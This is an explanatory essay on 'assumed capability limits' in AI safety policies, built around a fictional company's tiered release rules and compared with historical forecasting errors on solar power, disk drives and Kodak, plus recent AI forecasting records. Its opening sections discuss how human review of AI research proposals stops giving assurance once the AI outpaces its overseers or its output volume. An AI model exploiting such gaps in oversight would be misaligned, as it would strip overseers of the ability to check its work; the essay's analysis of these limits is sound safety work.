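# Assumed capability limits in AI safety plans

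## What is an assumed capability limit?

An assumed capability limit, or assumed limit, is the level of AI ability above which a safety plan has no instructions or its instructions no longer work. The plan may be a company's rules for releasing its models, an argument that a particular model is safe to sell, a list of ways criminals could misuse AI, or a research programme. Some authors state the limit openly, while others set one without noticing. The limit matters because many of these plans depend on AI becoming capable enough to be useful and then staying below it.

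Suppose a company called Larkfield publishes a policy with three levels. A Level 1 model answers questions about as well as a good reference library, and Larkfield sells it to anyone. A Level 2 model can do a trained technician's work if somebody else plans it. Larkfield sells it only to customers whose identity it has checked, and guards the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. A Level 3 model is as good as a good human researcher. It picks its own questions, designs experiments and writes up the results. Larkfield's senior scientists must read each proposal before anyone carries it out. The policy has no level for a model that is better than a good human researcher.

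If Larkfield then trains a model that is clearly better than its senior scientists, the staff will probably apply the Level 3 rules, their strictest. But those rules work because the reader of a proposal is about as capable as its writer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's thinking, points out that supervising a system more capable than its overseer is difficult, and becomes more so as the gap grows. A Larkfield scientist can still sign the form, but the signature gives very little assurance about the proposal.

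In this example, the instructions end at about the capability level where the safeguard stops working, but the two levels can differ. If a Level 3 model writes a thousand proposals a day, there are too few readers to keep up, and the safeguard stops working well within Level 3. The assumed limit is then that lower level, even if the document's headings suggest a higher one.

Larkfield's document is a *safety policy*, a developer's published rules for which safeguards its models require, depending on their capabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies that have published one. The boundaries between Larkfield's levels are *capability thresholds*, defined degrees of ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards.

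Safety engineers traditionally describe a risk by the severity and likelihood of the harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with the practice of AI developers, who mostly use capability thresholds to decide what risk to accept. The difference matters for assumed limits because a scale of capability levels has a highest level, while a rule that allows at most one fatal accident in a million years of operation applies to a machine of any power.

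Larkfield needs a *threat model* to decide where to set a threshold. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, how, and with what abilities. One of Larkfield's might describe a student who wants to make a pathogen but cannot do the laboratory steps alone. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Larkfield might argue that its Level 2 model is safe to sell because the model fails at the same laboratory steps as the student.

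The *safety margin* is the gap between a model's measured capability and the level at which a safeguard or argument fails. If the argument fails once a model can help with seven steps out of ten, and the model under test can help with three, the margin is four steps, or fewer if the testers didn't get the model's best performance. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers must allow for such shortfalls in testing, and for the chance that their safeguards fail, when they quantify the margin. A margin measured on one model applies only to that model, and a more capable successor starts with a smaller one.

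### Four endings to the same table

Larkfield's table of levels stops at Level 3. Its authors could have followed the table with any of these:

- "We do not expect AI to become much better than a good researcher." This is a forecast that capability will stop.
- "Stronger models are outside this version. We will write rules for them later." This is a declared scope, an assumed limit that the authors state openly, with higher levels deferred.
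- Nothing at all. This is silence.
- "We will not build a model above Level 3." This is an intended halt.

The table is identical in all four cases, and anyone who quotes only the table loses the difference.

A forecast that AI progress will stop at a certain level needs a mechanism that would stop it near that level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, lists several candidates. Developers may run short of new high-quality training data, or the next increase in scale may cost more than anyone will pay. Models that learn from human concepts may also prove unable to form new ones from raw data, a hypothesis the paper calls the abstraction barrier. Any of these could stop progress at some level, but only the abstraction barrier gives an obvious reason to expect it to stop near human level. Even then, Larkfield would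 have a problem, because it could run many copies of a Level 3 model at high speed. Shah and colleagues note that just automating present human abilities, at much larger scale and speed, could lead to results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish.

Genewein and colleagues themselves think a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, at least for collectives of AI systems, and that nobody can yet reliably predict where the plateau will come. Larkfield would be mistaken to treat that uncertainty as support for its forecast that progress will end at Level 3.

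A safety plan doesn't have to cover every level of capability at once, so declaring a limited scope can be sensible, as Shah and colleagues do. Their approach covers AI that does as well as the top one per cent of skilled adults across many kinds of mental work. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to future work. They do not expect progress to stop before then, and "no human ceiling" is one of their stated assumptions. They justify the deferral by *approximate continuity*, the assumption that capability does not jump far when compute and research effort grow gradually. If that holds, developers will meet somewhat stronger models before much stronger ones, and can test their methods on the way.

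Approximate continuity relates capability gains to inputs, though, and doesn't limit how fast those gains come in calendar time. The same paper describes it as plausible that AI will accelerate research until people have very little time to notice problems and react. If Larkfield needs eighteen months to devise safeguards for a Level 4, and its models will pass the top of Level 3 in six months, its declared scope is a mistake, even if it was stated candidly.

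Silence is harder to judge because a reader has to guess the reason for it. It does no harm in a short-lived document, such as single-model rules that Larkfield will withdraw when the next model comes out. In other documents, it can lead staff to apply the top rule to everything above it, as they did with the senior scientists. Silence also doesn't mean that anyone believed in a ceiling. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the pioneers of AI research thought human-level machines were imminent, yet mostly did not consider machines beyond that level. They had no theory of why progress would end there. The European code offers a partial remedy. METR quotes its requirement that a developer define at least one tier of risk that the model has not reached. A developer that complies always has a defined tier above its current model, though possibly only one.

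An intended halt is a promise about conduct, and eight of METR's twelve policies contain some version of it. Whether Larkfield will keep such a promise depends on whether its testers can detect the top of Level 3 before a model passes it, who has the authority to stop the work, and what competitors do in the meantime. Evidence about technology can't settle those questions. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, a page from the companion site to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes researchers who move on to each next obstacle "unless and until humanity steps in and forbids such research". The page may underrate the frictions that Genewein and colleagues list, but it does distinguish a stop that people impose from one that they only expect. A halt by one company also limits only that company's models. If Larkfield's threat model includes attackers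 who use a rival's AI, that AI could exceed Level 3 even if Larkfield halts there.

### Why a limit just above usefulness deserves suspicion

Larkfield did not pick its top level at random. A good researcher is what its customers want to hire, and a good researcher's work is about the hardest work that its senior scientists can check. Those are facts about customers and scientists, and neither gives a technical reason for AI progress to end there. When a plan's limit falls just above the point where AI becomes worth paying for and just below the point where the safeguards fail, perhaps someone has found a mechanism that happens to act in that narrow band. More likely the authors put the limit where they needed it. (Some research plans aim for such a band on purpose; the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls it the sweet spot.)

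A customer who pays for a good researcher would presumably pay more for a better one. This weakens a possible defense of Larkfield, that funding for further progress will end once customers have what they want. Costs also fall, so an ability that is too expensive to sell this year can be an ordinary product a few years later. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

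The best-known statement of the general point is Bostrom's, which compares AI progress to a train journey. However many stops come before human-level machine intelligence, Bostrom writes, that level "is not the final destination", and the train "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station". This makes two claims, that machine intelligence can go beyond human level and that progress might not slow down there. The first claim holds if the limits on human brains do not apply to machines. *Plenty of Room Above Us*, an online essay, traces the human level to accidents of evolution that do not constrain computers, such as the slow firing of neurons and the size of skull that fits through a birth canal.

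The claim about speed needs a further argument, which Bostrom takes from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again. If AI research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it, this loop weakens and progress past human level could be slow. In an article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom made his expectation conditional on continued scientific and technological progress and said he had no strong opinion about dates.

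Whether an assumed capability limit is sound depends almost entirely on how far AI advances. A plan that covers AI only up to the level of a good researcher fails when AI passes that level, however quickly that happens. The speed determines how much warning the authors get.

Chess is the clearest example of AI progress continuing past the level of the best humans. A program beat the world champion in 1997, and programs kept improving. Shah and colleagues give the best program in 2024 a rating of 3643, compared with Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882, the highest any human has reached. That gap implies the program would win 98.8 per cent of the time. They add that AI systems are becoming more general. They also searched for a principled argument that progress will stop at the level of the most capable humans and found none, which they call "somewhat anecdotal" evidence.

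Chess is an unusually favorable example, because a program can play itself millions of times and learn at once who won, while a research project may take months to judge. AI has begun to contribute to research, however. Genewein and colleagues cite an AI-built proof about the equations of fluid flow and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. But a machine can check answers in mathematics, as it can in chess, so laboratory science could still lag well behind.

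Kevin Kelly argues on his website, The Technium, that intelligence is not one dimension and that drawing it as a line from small animal to genius is misleading. He concludes that superhuman AI is a kind of myth. His premise is sound, and Genewein and colleagues likewise expect AI's abilities to be uneven, so that the first system with median human ability across most cognitive tasks will already be superhuman at many of them. But the premise doesn't help Larkfield, because without a single scale there is no single human level at which progress could stop. A model described as "as good as a good researcher" may be hopeless at some parts of research and beyond any checker's ability at others. Larkfield would then need a limit for each ability, and its plan would fail as soon as AI exceeded one that mattered.

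### The test

A reader can test a plan for an assumed limit by finding the highest level of capability that the plan covers, then asking what evidence there is that AI will stay below that level for as long as the plan must work.

It is easy to overlook how long an assumed limit has to hold. Suppose Larkfield's current model is at Level 2. If the directors have committed to rewriting the policy every twelve months, they need evidence about the next twelve months, plus however long new safeguards take to build. If nobody is responsible for rewriting it, they need evidence about the whole future, which they will not find. Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth of effective compute, a measure that combines hardware, spending and better algorithms. They multiply 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithmic efficiency to get 11.25, which they round down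 to ten. If the trend holds, a one-year plan has to work despite a tenfold increase in effective compute, and a three-year plan despite a thousandfold one. It is uncertain how much more capable a tenfold increase would make a model, which is a reason for Larkfield to keep a wide safety margin or revise the policy often.

The test puts the burden of proof on whoever expects AI to stay below the limit, because wrongly expecting a limit can do more harm than wrongly expecting progress. Shah and colleagues write that if they are wrong and the current way of building AI stops producing improvements, much of their research would lose its relevance. But their approach would "fail relatively gracefully", since AI that has nearly stopped improving leaves less need for protection against severe harm. If Larkfield counts on a limit and AI keeps improving, its scientists will be signing proposals that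 they cannot judge.

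## What did established organisations get wrong about technologies that kept improving?

For many years, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, published projections in its annual *World Energy Outlook* that greatly underestimated how much solar power the world would build. In early 2016, the agency projected that the world would add 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year, and that growth would level out from 2017 and start to decline, according to Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024). In 2024 the world added 553 gigawatts, about eleven times the projected rate, according to PV Tech's *World adds 553GW of solar capacity in 2024 as energy demand grows*.

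The 2016 edition was typical. pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported that the baseline in the 2018 edition projected that yearly solar additions would fall steadily, to about 90 gigawatts by 2035. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, a post on the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's website, describes the pattern across editions, using a graph by the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra. Each year the agency raised its starting point to match what the world had just installed and projected roughly flat additions from there, and the next year's installations exceeded the projection.

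If yearly additions stay flat, total capacity grows by the same amount each year. To rise from 50 gigawatts to 553 in eight years, yearly additions have to grow by about 35 per cent a year.

A journal study of every IEA Outlook published from 1993 to 2022, summarised by pv magazine, found that the agency's projections were largely accurate for total energy demand but largely too low for renewables, above all solar. Total energy demand changes slowly, while solar power was multiplying.

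The agency's defense is that these numbers were never forecasts. Its main scenario at the time, the New Policies Scenario, projected the effects of policies that governments had already adopted or announced. pv magazine USA's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth?* (2020) unsympathetically summarizes the defense as a claim that the Outlook isn't a forecast and that this accounts for any error. The defense has some merit. If a government introduces a new subsidy, a projection that held subsidies fixed will be too low even if no one made a mistake. In the terms of the Larkfield example, the agency had a declared scope, and many readers took it for a forecast.

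Fixed policy can't explain the whole shortfall, though. In 2020 the agency made a major change to its assumptions about the cost of financing wind and solar projects, and its outlook rose significantly, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). The agency also publishes shorter-range market reports that it does call forecasts, and it had to keep raising those too. Its 2021 forecast for that year's renewable additions was nearly 40 per cent above the one it had made a year earlier, partly because the pandemic delayed construction less than the agency had expected.

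The International Energy Agency's forecast that annual solar additions will level off may soon come true. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the agency's 2025 Outlook has additions averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year to 2035, close to the 2024 level. The agency had already cut its renewables forecast for 2025 to 2030 by 5 per cent because it expected less solar, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Its earlier misses are a reason to ask what has changed, but they don't show that it is wrong this time.

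### A forecast without a document

The most repeated story of this kind is about mobile phones. In the version told by WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, AT&T hired the consultancy McKinsey in 1980, and McKinsey projected 900,000 mobile subscribers in the United States by 2000. The article puts the actual number at 109 million, about 120 times the forecast.

The outcome is well documented, but the forecast McKinsey reportedly gave AT&T is not. The Clinton White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology* (2000) counts 86 million American subscribers at the end of 1999 and more than 100 million during 2000. For the forecast, WatersTechnology cites no report. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, published by So What?, moves the date to the early 1980s, when nobody was forecasting smartphones. It also makes the forecast worldwide and cites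 McKinsey's website as the source. Quotewise attributes a third version to the author Salim Ismail, in which the forecast is "fewer than one million" phones in use.

None of these retellings leads to a McKinsey document. Whether the forecast was American or worldwide also changes the size of the error by several times, since the White House paper forecast over 600 million subscribers worldwide by the end of 2000. McKinsey may well have made such a forecast, but without the document nobody can tell what question AT&T asked, or whether 900,000 was a central estimate or the low end of a range. The story therefore shouldn't count as evidence of how large organisations forecast.

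### Christensen's crossing lines

In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, used *Disk/Trend Report*, a trade publication to which disk-drive makers gave their sales figures. The publication forecast how many drives of each new type the industry would ship, and Christensen compared those forecasts with actual shipments over each type's first four years.

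Christensen had forecasts for five types of disk drive. Two of them, the 14-inch Winchester and the 2.5-inch drive, sold to the same kinds of customer as the previous generation, and the forecasts were off by 7 and 8 per cent. The other three sold first to new kinds of customer, and the errors were 35 per cent (3.5-inch), 265 per cent (5.25-inch) and 550 per cent (1.8-inch). The 5.25-inch and 1.8-inch forecasts must have been too low, because shipments can't fall short of a forecast by more than 100 per cent. The forecasters used the same methods for all five types. They interviewed leading customers and experts, analysed trends and built economic models. Those methods work when the customers exist and can be interviewed. Five drive types is a very small sample, but Christensen included the forecasts that were fairly accurate.

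Christensen's explanation of why established companies miss such products depends on two rates of growth. Suppose that buyers of large computers need a drive that holds 100 megabytes, and that their needs grow by 20 per cent a year. A new small drive holds only 20 megabytes, but its capacity grows by 50 per cent a year. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Buyers need (MB) | Small drive holds (MB) | Share of need | Shortfall (MB) |
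| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 80 |
| 2 | 144 | 45 | 31% | 99 |
| 4 | 207 | 101 | 49% | 106 |
| 6 | 299 | 228 | 76% | 71 |
| 8 | 430 | 513 | 119% | none |

In year four, a company that makes large drives asks its best customers about the small one. They answer, correctly, that it holds half of what they need. The shortfall in megabytes has grown since year 0, so a manager who tracks it will conclude that the small drive is falling further behind, even though the share of the need it meets is growing by a quarter every year. The small drive's capacity reaches what these customers need a little after year seven.

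Meanwhile the small drive has been selling to other customers, such as makers of desktop computers, who care more about size and price. Those sales pay for its improvement but are too small to interest the established company. Christensen points out that a firm with $4 billion in revenue that wants to grow by 20 per cent in a year must find $800 million of new business, and no new market starts out that large. By the time the small drive is good enough for the large computers, the established company's own drives may hold more than its customers can use, in which case adding capacity won't win them back.

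The established company assumes in its plan that the small drive will keep falling short of what its customers need, though its staff may never have written that down. They form this assumption by asking customers about the drive as it is today.

### How much of the theory survives checking

The table assumes that buyers' needs grow by 20 per cent a year. If they grow by 40 per cent instead, the small drive takes 23 years to meet them, and if they grow as fast as the drive improves, it never does. So the theory depends on buyers' needs growing fairly slowly.

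King and Baatartogtokh (2015), in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, tested this and three other parts of the theory. They took 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had given as examples, and interviewed one or more experts on each, without mentioning the theory until the end. In 60 of the cases, the experts did not think established companies were offering more than customers needed. For example, data rates on office networks rose quickly, and customers found uses for all the added speed. In 24 cases the experts doubted that the established firms had been meaningfully improving their products. In 30 they disputed that those firms could have responded, and in 29 the firms did not flounder. Only seven cases fitted all four parts of the theory.

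This seriously weakens the theory as a general account of business failure, especially since Christensen and Raynor chose the cases themselves. It does less to weaken the narrower point that matters for safety plans, that people judge an improving product by its present performance. The experts gave that point some support. A historian of publishing told King and Baatartogtokh that managers of photo-offset printing companies had doubted that digital printing would ever reach the speed and quality they needed.

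Takahashi, Shintaku and Ohkawa (2013) found that Christensen's original graph of disk-drive performance, which he reused in several publications, changes shape and vertical axis from one to another. The unit on that axis determines whether a new drive appears to start behind the old one and overtake it, or to continue the old trend. The invented table has the same weakness, since it shows only megabytes per drive. In megabytes per cubic inch, the small drive might have been ahead from the start.

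The historian Jill Lepore made the best-known attack in a *New Yorker* article, *The Disruption Machine* (2014). Slate's *Clayton Christensen and disruptive innovation* (2014) describes her rereading of Christensen's examples as the strongest part of it. Christensen had presented Seagate, a disk-drive company, as a model victim of disruption, but it was still one of the industry's leaders when Lepore wrote. Will Oremus of Slate, quoted in EdSurge's *Disputing the theory behind disruptive innovation* (2014), thought that Lepore had picked convenient cases just as Christensen had, and that neither set settled the matter. That seems right, so King and Baatartogtokh's check of all 77 cases is stronger evidence than the examples either side chose.

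Christensen had spent years warning managers not to underestimate products that were getting better, but some of his own predictions were poor. In 2006 he predicted the end of the iPod, and in 2007 he underestimated the iPhone, saying it would not succeed (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *Apple and the crisis of disruption*).

### Kodak had the forecast

Steven Sasson, an engineer at Kodak, built a digital camera in 1975 and predicted that the technology would challenge photographic film, which made Kodak most of its money, in 15 to 20 years. Kodak is therefore not a simple case of a company failing to see digital photography coming, though people often cite it as one. BGR's *The Invention Of Digital Cameras Was Almost Buried At Kodak* recounts that senior managers were unimpressed at first because they thought people would prefer prints to poor digital images. The table shows the same mistake in year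 four. But image quality improved, Kodak's managers came to see the threat, and by 1989 Sasson's forecast looked about right.

At least part of Kodak had a good forecast well before digital cameras took the market, but the company still declined. Its difficulty by then was deciding what to do, and a company can foresee such a decline yet have no good way to avoid it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Real Lessons From Kodak’s Decline* describes a business that depended on scale. Film factories had large fixed costs, so each fall in sales made the remaining film more expensive to produce. When Kodak discontinued a film to save money, it pushed that film's users, many of them professionals, towards digital cameras. As film sales fell, shops also gave film less shelf space.

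*Festschrift*, a history of Kodak's research laboratories, places more blame on the managers, whose conservative culture made them slow to pursue new opportunities. The two accounts are compatible, and it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. On either account, predicting digital photography earlier or more accurately would probably have helped Kodak little unless somebody had the authority and a reason to act on the prediction.

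### Why people underestimate growth

One cause of such errors is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, who define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively".

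In classic experiments from 1975, the Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the start of a growing series and asked them to continue it by intuition. If a series follows the formula y = e^(bx), each step multiplies it by e^b. People correctly multiplied at each step, but they used a multiplier of about e^(βb), where β was typically below 0.2, meaning they accounted for less than a fifth of the exponent.

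Wagenaar and Timmers give the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 as an example in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so four steps later the series reaches about 8,100. A person with a β of 0.2 multiplies by 1.22 instead and reaches about 330. Shown something that doubles every year, the same person would expect it to grow fourfold in ten years, but it would grow about a thousandfold.

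People can get worse at estimating growth when they have more data. Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden series that covered the same range, but some students saw three numbers from it, some five and some seven. The students who saw seven did worse, with estimates about a third as large as those of the students who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this, on the theory that people judge growth by the differences between neighboring numbers, which shrink when the numbers are closer together. Students who saw three numbers were no more sensitive to the rate of growth, but they were more willing to write down a large estimate.

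If this finding carries over to organisations, a team that checks a trend every month could underestimate it more than a team that checks once a year. Whether it does is quite uncertain, because the students had to guess within twenty seconds for each problem, while a forecaster can calculate the trend in a spreadsheet.

Later experiments found the bias in other settings. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) showed 521 people scatterplots and asked them to extend the trend. The participants extended straight lines accurately but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, as real data usually are. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) found that people saw the spread of the virus as roughly linear, and that correcting this made them more willing to support restrictions.

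Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth doesn't remove the bias. In an epidemic experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83 and 91 per cent of the people estimating case numbers believed that others would guess too low, but they guessed too low themselves. Changing how the numbers are presented works better. People in that experiment were less biased when they read how long cases took to double than when they read a daily growth rate. Ciccione and colleagues found that a logarithmic scale helped, since it turns constant percentage growth into a straight line. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar (1977) inverted the series so that people saw a quantity shrinking instead of growing. This made the error considerably smaller, and with numerical series about a quarter of the people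 got the answer right.

The fixed-policy convention and the assumptions about financing costs are better-documented causes of the IEA's solar projections than this bias is. The projections do resemble the bias, since someone who treated exponential growth as linear would draw a flat line for yearly additions. But the IEA produced its Outlooks with a large simulation of energy markets that its staff had developed over more than twenty years. Intuition could still have influenced which inputs the staff chose or which results they accepted as plausible, though nothing in the published record shows that it did.

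The evidence for wishful forecasting is weaker and comes mostly from individual cases. Christensen describes one at Hewlett-Packard, which developed a 1.3-inch disk drive called the Kittyhawk in the early 1990s. Executives required the drive to bring in $150 million a year within three years. After that target was set, the team looked for a market that could meet it and settled on hand-held computers, and a market research firm agreed with them. The hand-held computers sold badly, so the expected demand for the drive never arrived.

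Organisations' forecasts are plausibly biased towards what their business needs. Hewlett-Packard's Kittyhawk team was too optimistic, and its project depended on optimism. The same pressure would lead a company that depends on film sales to underestimate digital cameras. But cases like the Kittyhawk can't show how often this happens, or whether a particular error was honest. Hewlett-Packard's customers had also committed heavily to hand-held computers, so its forecast was at least widely shared.

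### The technologies that did stall

Famous cases of organisations dismissing a technology that later succeeded can't show how often "it will stop about here" turns out to be wrong. Consultants must often have advised against technologies that went nowhere, but few people tell those stories.

Supersonic passenger flight is the standard counterexample. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976. A forecaster of that time who extended the trend in airliner speeds would have expected faster aircraft to follow. Instead, airlines retired Concorde in 2003 and kept flying below the speed of sound. A successor was physically possible, but fuel costs and noise over land made it a bad business.

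Two of Christensen's predictions also proved wrong. In 2003 he and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace radiation-based medical imaging. But X-ray tomography improved as well, magnetic resonance imaging followed, and ultrasound stayed in specialised uses such as prenatal care. Earlier, Christensen and Joseph Bower had warned disk-drive companies not to ignore the 1.8-inch drive. When Gary Marks, a marketing executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, they replied that he was making the mistake they had described. By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more, as King and Baatartogtokh note, while the 2.5-inch drives that were supposed to be in danger still sold.

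The 1.8-inch drive is also the product that *Disk/Trend Report* underestimated by 550 per cent. The trade forecast was too low for the drive's first four years, and Christensen's was too high for the decades after. The errors ran in opposite directions because the forecasts covered different periods, so someone with a three-year plan could have needed the opposite warning from someone with a thirty-year plan.

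Cost and noise stopped Concorde, and better rivals stopped ultrasound and the small drive. A forecaster could have named these causes beforehand and argued about them. The IEA's flat lines had no comparable cause behind them, or at least none that held up from one edition to the next.

Selection bias affects the solar case less than the others, because the journal study covered every Outlook over thirty years and reported the accurate projections as well as the inaccurate ones. Still, critics noticed the IEA because its solar projections were so inaccurate. The evidence supports the fairly modest conclusion that competent organisations with good data can underestimate a fast-improving technology for many years in a row. It doesn't show how likely a randomly chosen technology is to keep improving.

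### Where the comparison with AI fails

The companies in Christensen's cases were judging other companies' products, and their profits depended on those products staying bad, whereas an AI company is judging its own models. It raises money on the expectation that they will improve, and its leaders often predict fast progress in public. If wishful thinking affects their forecasts, it should mostly make them too high.

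An AI company can also decide not to train its next model, so its forecast of its own models is partly a statement of intent. The makers of large drives had no control over a rival's small drive, and Larkfield has none over its competitors' models.

Another difference is that AI ability has no agreed unit of measurement. The IEA's forecasts were in gigawatts, so its errors were visible within a year of each edition. Larkfield might judge by one test that its model is far below Level 3 and by another that the model has already passed it. Takahashi and colleagues found a similar problem with disk drives, where the conclusions changed with the choice of axis.

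Kodak is the closest match, because it too developed the technology that it failed to plan for. Kodak had a correct internal forecast, but its film business carried on as before. Larkfield could repeat this even if nobody there doubts that AI will improve. Its sales staff could tell investors to expect models better than any human researcher within two years, while its safety policy still ends at Level 3 because different people wrote it, for the models they had at the time. Larkfield could find the mistake by comparing the safety policy with what it tells investors, without needing a better forecast.

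## Has AI outrun its forecasts, and might it now level off?

Over the past 18 months, AI has mostly improved faster on tests of skill than forecasters expected, while its effects on national output and employment have been about as small as they expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared different groups' predictions from early 2025 onwards with what happened. The public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

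Todd's own forecasts were too low as well. In August 2025 he joined LEAP, a panel of forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, he predicted that the best AI would score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. The best score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026, so his 2030 forecast nearly came true more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23 per cent for the end of 2026, which was well above the panel's average, but AI had already scored 53 per cent at the end of 2025.

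Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, so a formal tournament is a useful check on him. In 2022 the institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters for probabilities on 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
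| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These surprises are less independent than they seem, because one good language model raises several scores at once. Still, both groups' forecasts were too low on all four.

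The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did. So the low AI forecasts don't reflect a general habit of underrating new technology, though the solar projections might have suggested one. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly.

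The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey, and their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem was about 2054. AI solved one such problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. In November 2026 it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

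That survey follows earlier rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers in the 2022 round gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and that by the 2023 round the date had already moved to 2047.

The LEAP experts did better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (such as the Riemann hypothesis or the fluid-flow problem) by 2040. A proof in 2026 doesn't contradict that forecast, but it does show that a forecast for 2040 is little help in planning for the next year. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

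### Forecasts that were right, and some that were too high

Forecasters did much better in an AI Digest newsletter survey that the research group Epoch AI reviewed. At the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what several numbers would be at the end of that year.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
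| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also didn't have to foresee the whole rise on FrontierMath, since OpenAI's o3 model had raised the record from 2 to 24 per cent around the time of the survey. But they took the recent trend seriously and were close on most of the benchmarks, which shows that near-term AI progress isn't inherently unpredictable.

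The forecasters' worst benchmark prediction was for hacking, where some hadn't extended the existing trend and others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores. They also gave a median chance of only 30 per cent that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high that year, and OpenAI did raise it. Safety policies exist largely because of abilities like these, so whoever sets Larkfield's thresholds has less reason than an investor to be reassured by the forecasters' good average over five benchmarks.

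Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Some prominent predictions of AI progress were far too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public forecasts, and four of the five whose deadlines have passed were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to be writing 90 per cent of code by then, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

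This looks much worse for company leaders than Todd's verdict does, partly because the predictions that get the most attention tend to be the most extreme. The scoring also differs. A pass-or-fail grade treats a prediction that comes true a year late like one that never does, but a safety plan has to cope with capabilities that arrive late too. Hinton's error is different, because a profession becomes obsolete only when hospitals, regulators and patients change what they do, however good the software is.

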